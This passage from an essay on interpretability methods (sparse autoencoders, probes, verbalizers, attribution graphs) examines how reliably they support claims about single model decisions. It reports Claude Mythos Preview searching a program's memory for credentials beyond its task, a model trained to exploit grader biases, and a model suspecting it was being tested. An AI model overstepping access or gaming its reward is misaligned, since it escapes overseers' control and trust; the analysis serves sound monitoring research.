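A verbalizer might also be paraphrasing the nearby text, an objection that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. Hidden vectors contain a lot of information about the text, so describing an obviously risky command as "risky" may add little to what a reader can already see. Descriptions that go beyond the text are more informative, but they can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. The system card's verbalizer was an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview and may have had its own associations with such sessions.

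Agreement between an SAE feature and a verbalizer is weaker evidence than agreement between two methods with independent errors. Suppose each gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless sessions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of harmless sessions. If the verbalizer gave a false alarm in half the cases where the SAE feature did, both would be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

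Verbalizers can also miss things. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of tokens right next to this remark didn't mention the suspicion.

### Supervised probes and SAE features

Researchers who know which concept they want to detect can train a linear probe on labelled hidden vectors instead of looking for an SAE feature. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary methods used the hidden vector at the last token of each text, and the SAE probes used up to 128 SAE features computed from the same vector.

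The SAE probes did better than the ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers had expected them to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. Using each feature's maximum over the whole text raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6% on a subset of the tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

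Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They trained probes on some methods of disguising harmful requests and tested them on others. A linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

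Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop on new kinds of prompt to 0.039. Largely because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

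Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's verbalizers, objected that such experiments don't test how well an SAE breaks up hidden vectors. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a human-defined concept such as harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept that is 98% correlated with harmful intent. A probe trained on human labels would then match those labels better, but a feature for the model's concept might better predict what the model does.

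This objection seems right, and it applies to probes too. A successful probe shows that the hidden vector contains enough information to classify the text. But the probe may combine many other features that happen to predict the concept, so its success doesn't show that the model represented the concept as a single feature.

Probes can also fail on new combinations of concepts, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue. Suppose we train a probe for cooking in the plane on tokens that each have one active concept in the amount 1. The probe's score is the second number in the vector minus the first. This gives 1 for cooking, −1 for French and 0 for law, so a cutoff of 0.5 works perfectly. But a French recipe at $(1,1)$ scores 0, so the probe misses the cooking. A probe that is highly accurate on one set of texts may therefore still fail on an unusual transcript.

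For the practical question of whether a prompt is harmful, these results still favour a probe over an SAE feature whenever good labels exist.

### Discovering concepts and detecting them

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In detection and steering, the researcher acts on a concept chosen in advance, whereas in discovery the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for and uses the SAE to get a list of candidates. The paper argues that SAEs have succeeded at finding unknown concepts, and that the negative results concern known ones.

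One example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers use SAE features to find candidate concepts, such as surprise, then label the headlines for surprise directly and test whether it predicts clicks. If the original feature missed half the surprising headlines, the direct labels would correct for this, but a detector with the same fault would misclassify those headlines.

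Their other main example fits this argument less well. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in a Claude model before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. This discovery was also a claim about a particular token, and nobody can tell from the text what the model was representing at the end of the first line. Even after discovering the concept, the researchers had to intervene on the model to confirm the claim.

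Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that SAEs may yet become competitive at detecting them. Marks thought that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from discovering unanticipated problems, and that more came from overseeing a model's thinking when no data could isolate the relevant concept.

SAEs are also not always the best tool for discovery. Smith and colleagues used a feature for question marks to discover that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have detected questions instead of harmfulness. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. SAE features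 revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the objective that connected them, and access to the SAE didn't reliably help the investigators find that objective.

The distinction between discovery and detection is still useful for transcript monitoring. An unreliable feature can work well for discovery, such as flagging transcripts for someone to read. But claiming that the model represented its action as morally wrong is detection, which requires the feature to be right on that token.

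### What would make a single reading trustworthy

The most useful evidence would be error rates on similar inputs. Suppose the guilt feature reaches the observed level in 60 of 100 coding sessions where the model clearly breaks a rule, and in 3 of 500 sessions with harmless workarounds. That level is then 100 times as likely in a rule-breaking session as in a harmless one. If other evidence had put the chance of rule-breaking at 5%, the reading would raise it to 84%, while a starting chance of 1% would rise only to 50%.

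With three false firings in 500 harmless sessions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.7%, which would reduce the 84% to about 65%.

These labels describe what the model did, since nobody has labels for what it represented. A partial solution is to change the input in ways that should affect the representation and check whether the reading changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and for every test their verbalizer detected suspicion of being tested no more often than before. They caution that this doesn't make the readings probabilities.

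To help rule out accidents of training, we could find the closest matches to the guilt feature in SAEs trained with other random seeds and check whether they fire on the same token. We could also keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a per-token solver. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that an encoder learns which concepts usually occur together in its training data, whereas a solver uses only the dictionary and the vector. A solver is therefore a good check on unusual transcripts, where the encoder is most likely to be wrong. But solvers were less consistent than encoders on Pythia-160M, so a disagreement wouldn't show which was wrong. Even if all the methods agreed, the feature's name could still be wrong.

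A report should also give the feature's score and its cutoff, because a firing far above the cutoff is less likely to depend on the exact wording. The score's percentile among harmless sessions of similar length would be more informative than its percentile among all transcripts.

With these figures, Anthropic could state a probability and the assumptions behind it. Using the invented numbers above, it might report an 84% chance that the session involved rule-breaking, assuming a 5% chance beforehand, with 65% as a cautious estimate. It would need to estimate separately the probability that the model was representing guilt, which would be lower if the feature also responds to rule-breaking without guilt.

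## Claims that a particular decision used a concept

Suppose a French feature was correctly active on a prompt, and the model replied in French. To say that it replied in French *because* it registered the prompt as French, we also need it to be true in this case that the reply would have been in another language, or at least less likely to be in French, if the feature had been inactive and everything else had been the same. When this is true, we can say that the decision used the concept.

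### This cancer and cancer in general

The claims "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking caused this cancer" differ in the same way. Comparing smokers with similar non-smokers is enough to establish the first. The second is true only if this patient would not have developed the cancer without smoking. (Philosophers call these type causation and token causation. I will call the second "single-case causation", because a token here is a piece of text.)

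We can infer a lot about single cases from a strong general effect. Suppose 20% of smokers develop a certain cancer, compared with 1% of otherwise similar non-smokers. Then at least 19 in 20 of the smokers' cancers would not have occurred without smoking. If the rates were 1.2% and 1%, that share could be anything from one in six to all of them, because smoking might also have prevented the cancer in some people who would otherwise have developed it.

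Suppose removing the French direction from a language model reduces the share of French prompts that get French replies from 90% to 60%. At least a third of the French replies then depended on that direction, but the averages don't show which ones. The experiments on the refusal direction mostly produced such averages.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the two kinds of claim on different rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

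| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | Prompts with a high projection on the French direction tend to get French replies. |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B on average? | Removing the French direction makes French replies less common over many prompts. |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Without the French direction, this reply would have been in English. |

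Evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy (association, intervention, counterfactual) does not establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

That seems too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one internal change, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's life without cigarettes. If the model chooses words at random, researchers can compare the words' probabilities. The harder problem, which the paper also raises, is deciding what to hold fixed. Removing a direction is a precise change to a list of numbers, but the result may not match what would have happened if the concept had been absent.

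The paper also includes a pilot study of how often researchers claim more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned a rung to the wording of each claim and a rung to the method behind it. For 99 of 185 claims (53.5%), the wording was on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 76 of these claims and two rungs for the other 23. One-rung gaps typically occurred when a paper measured an average effect of an intervention and then referred to "the circuit" for a behaviour. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average share of claims worded on a higher rung than their method, at 64%.

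These figures depend heavily on how the study classified ordinary verbs. It counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual language, so if a paper trained a classifier on hidden vectors and wrote that the model "represents" French, its claim would be rated two rungs above its evidence. Many researchers use "represents" to mean only that some direction separates French from other text, which such a paper can show. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions reduces the share to 47%. Seven language models also agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against citing the count as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

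### The argument in four premises

To conclude from a feature that a decision used a concept, we need four premises:

1. The feature was active on this input.
2. Its name fits this input.
3. Removing it changes this output.
4. No other concept supplied the component that we removed.

If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 66%.

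The previous section covered the first two premises. An experiment can test the third, and the fourth is easy to miss because the same experiment seems to test it too.

The token at $(2,1)$ in the plane could come from a French recipe or a French legal text. Suppose later layers make the model reply with a numbered list whenever the second number is above 0.5. Removing the cooking direction leaves $(2,0)$, so the numbered list disappears. If the text was a recipe, the model used cooking to choose the format. If it was a legal text, cooking was not active, and law supplied the whole component along the cooking direction. The experiment gives the same result either way because it starts from the same vector and removes the same component, whichever concept produced it.

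Setting an SAE feature to zero has the same problem. If the encoder gives cooking an activation of 1, subtracting that amount of the cooking direction leaves $(2,0)$, as before. If the encoder outputs the code for the legal text, there is no cooking activation to remove. The result therefore depends on the first premise, that the encoder produced the right code.

Tests over many inputs can expose this problem, as we saw earlier. For a single input, we could instead edit the text, for example by replacing the ingredients with machine parts and keeping the layout. If the projection on the cooking direction then fell and the list disappeared, cooking would be a more likely explanation. This test is imperfect because the edit changes other concepts too.

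In a real model, the fourth premise is most doubtful when the projection is weak or a closely related concept is strongly active. In the earlier calculation for Gemma 2 2B, most of the projection on an active concept's direction came from that concept, but only about 1% of the directions with projections above 0.5 belonged to active concepts. Someone who searched the token for high projections, removed one and saw the output change would probably have removed interference.

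### When removal gives the wrong answer

The third premise can also fail when the model did use the concept. The earlier prompt is in French and also contains an instruction to answer in French. If either is enough to produce a French reply, removing only one leaves the reply in French. By the definition at the start of this section, the model then used neither, which is clearly wrong. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the remedy is to remove both together as well as each separately.

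Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers remove attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. So if removing a head has a small effect, the head might have done little, or later parts might have compensated for its loss.

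Removing a component can also make it seem necessary when it is not. When neuroscientists temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The immediate effect apparently comes from disturbing other circuits, not from losing a function that only this region can perform. Removing a direction from a hidden vector might similarly disturb later layers that normally receive it.

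Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Removing a component can show that it matters without showing what it does. They recommend testing a proposed role by predicting in advance which internal quantities should change and which should stay the same.

### How to compute an attribution graph

Researchers can use attribution graphs to make predictions of this kind for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built on earlier work to develop the version described here. Their method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the SAE mentioned earlier.

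A typical transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. A transcoder feature reads the hidden vector at one layer and helps to predict the MLP's output at that layer and all later ones:

$$z^{(\ell)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} D^{(\ell' \to \ell)} z^{(\ell')}$$

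Here $z^{(\ell)}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{(\ell)}$ is the predicted output of the MLP there. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction.
2. They add the difference between the real and predicted outputs as a fixed error, so that the result matches the original model exactly.
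3. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its hidden vectors. This makes the score of each feature a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.
4. They draw a node for each input token, each active feature, each error and each likely output word.
5. They compute the edges between nodes, then remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

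The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the target's score. This weight covers every route through the frozen attention that doesn't pass through another feature.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" fires when its score is above 1.2. A Texas feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.0. A feature for capitals, with activation 1.5 and weight 0.4, contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.1. The score is 1.5, so the feature fires. According to the graph, without Texas the score would be 0.5 and the feature would not fire.

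The weight of each edge includes the source feature's activation as a factor, so the graph depends on the codes for this prompt. If the encoder gave the Texas feature an activation of 1 instead of 2, its edge would be half as large, and error nodes or other features would have to account for the difference. A concept without its own feature would have no node.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what caused them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which fired on an average token. Its predictions had a normalised error of about 22%.

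### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

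The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". In the other, Dallas contributed to "Austin" more directly. The researchers grouped similar features by hand, then intervened on these groups in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. |
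| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for saying a capital weakened, and the Texas features hardly changed. |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | The model gave an answer that was not a capital. |
| Replace the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland | The model answered "Sacramento". |

When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of another state, the model named that state's capital. This is the best evidence that the name "Texas" fits. Damage to the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the other state's capital. The result also makes it less likely that the Texas features mattered only because they overlapped with something unrelated.

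It's less clear whether the model *needed* Texas to say "Austin" on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values. This goes further than removing Texas and might also overcome the more direct route from Dallas. Testing whether the model needed Texas would mean setting the activations to zero, and the model could conceivably still have said "Austin".

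### A rhyme planned in advance

The rhyming couplet mentioned earlier began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the graph connected them to the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

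They then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote towards "habit" instead. The intervention also changed words in the middle of the line, as one would expect if the model had been preparing for a particular ending. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the final word was affected only if they did this at the line break. The added feature therefore probably did not just make "green" more likely wherever it was added.

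This is strong evidence that the model used a plan when it wrote this couplet. Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the planned word in 70% of cases. (One of the successes they list ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.) These interventions show that planning features can control a line, but not that the model planned the original lines in those poems. They found no features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not have planned those lines, or the transcoder may have missed the plans.

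### Checking a feature's name with arithmetic

Researchers can check a feature's name much more thoroughly in arithmetic because they can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded which features fired on each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Earlier, when they had only read texts on which such features fired, they had mistaken one for a feature that represented a sum ending in 5.

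The same feature later fired unexpectedly in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature's name therefore fit this input, though a reader might call this a false firing because nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

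Even here, the effects were only roughly predictable. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both ones digits were 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the result was 91.

### What the graphs leave out

These are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the findings captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

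One reason is that the graphs treat attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected where the model attended.

A decision can also depend on a feature that did *not* fire. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. An answer about Michael Jordan may therefore depend on the "can't answer" features being inactive, but a standard attribution graph omits them because it includes only active features.

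Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid". They compare the simplified model behind a graph to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. This loss of accuracy is a serious problem for counterfactuals because removing a feature completely can be a large change.

The approximation was tested in two ways. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the same changes were made to the simplified model and the original, their effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore identify which features are likely to matter without accurately predicting the effect of removing one.

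The design of the intervention experiments also somewhat favoured the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method guarantees that some effects on features before the chosen layer will agree with the graph, so they consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

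### A refusal with the wrong explanation

In April 2025, Anthropic published preliminary notes on a model's refusal of a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one. In the graph, features for bombs activated features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal. This would be easy to report as "the model refused because it recognised a bomb".

One of the bomb features that contributed to the harmful-request features fired more strongly on the question "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answered. When the researchers ignored this feature and traced the other causes of the harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes.

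The graph also showed little influence from the word "make", so the researchers replaced it with "detect". The model still refused, and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. It even refused the simple question "How do I detect a B O M B?", but answered it when "bomb" was written normally. The unusual spelling evidently contributed to the refusal. The researchers speculated that it resembled attempts to bypass safety training, but found no direct evidence for this.

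The bomb feature also fired strongly on a harmless prompt that the model didn't refuse, so the feature wasn't enough on its own to cause a refusal. It may still have been necessary. The model might have refused the original prompt only because it had both a bomb and a strange spelling, in which case removing either would have prevented the refusal. To test this, we could remove the bomb feature on the original prompt, or spell out a harmless word in the same way.

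The notes also describe features that seemed to be specifically about making bombs because the texts used to name them were too similar. On a wider range of prompts, one of these features was more active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than on "How to make a bomb". A graph labelled from the original texts would have attributed the refusal to a more specific concept than the feature's activity supported.

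The graph was still useful because it led the researchers to discover that the odd spelling made refusals more likely. They confirmed this from the model's replies alone.

### When removing one feature switches on another

An SAE's firing rule can make the effects of an intervention harder to interpret. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero at one layer. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed which features fired at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

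An ordinary attribution graph misses these changes because it predicts new activations only for the features that were already active. In the earlier TopK example, three features may fire and the highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.1 and 1.0. If an intervention lowers the third score to 0.9 and leaves the others alone, the graph predicts that the third activation will fall from 1.1 to 0.9. But that activation falls to zero, and the fourth feature's activation rises from zero to 1.0. A change of 0.2 in one score therefore changes the code by about 1.5 in Euclidean distance.

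Li's solution was to add the predicted change to every feature's score and then apply the TopK rule again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted change of the code from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1.

One might expect these better activations to give a better prediction of the model's output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, using each method's predicted code to estimate how an intervention would change the model's preference for the correct verb form:

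| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original features only | 0.146 |
| Features selected again | 0.285 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |

Selecting the features again almost doubled the error and was worse than predicting that the intervention would do nothing.

This is because much of the change was in the code, not the model. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the reconstruction changes abruptly even if the hidden vector barely moves. The reconstruction error then changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's output test kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing cancelled the excess.

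If we remove a feature for risk and a feature for caution appears at the next layer, the model may not have become more cautious, because the caution feature may have been just below the cutoff before the removal. The change in the output is better evidence, and we can measure it by running the model again. On Li's graphics processor, recomputing the effects of 48 interventions exactly was also about three times as fast as predicting them with the new method.

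The study used only two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, so its results may not apply to much larger ones. The output test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li also found that the problem was much smaller in ReLU SAEs, whose activations fall smoothly to zero. Features that started or stopped firing accounted for 5% of the change in the ReLU SAEs' codes, compared with 73% to 84% for the public TopK SAEs. The transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs use JumpReLU, which also has an abrupt cutoff, but Li did not test it.

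### More or less of the same feature

Anthropic's experiments on the session in which Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials raise a different difficulty. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired at several points, most strongly when the model suggested reading the credentials from a running program's memory. Anthropic reran the session, adding or subtracting different amounts of this feature's direction.

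Adding the direction and subtracting it both made the model search the program's memory less often. When the researchers added it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. When they subtracted it, the model didn't consider searching the memory and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made the bad behaviour more common, and adding a larger amount led to refusals.

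Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. A small amount of the feature may bring the action to mind, while a large amount triggers a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, including "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarity was 0.13, so these emotions explain little of the feature's direction.

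The result complicates Anthropic's speculation that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. If the feature had acted only as a warning, subtracting it should have made the search more common. But subtracting it made the search less common, so the feature may have helped produce the idea.

By the counterfactual definition, the search therefore probably used whatever the feature represents. But this was one session with an earlier version of the model. Anthropic also steered at every token, and subtracting a large amount can remove far more of the feature than was present. Setting its activation to zero only where it fired would test the third premise more closely. Even if that stopped the search, other concepts, such as memory access, might have supplied part of the component. The model might also have used the idea of risky code to find a method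 without weighing the risk.
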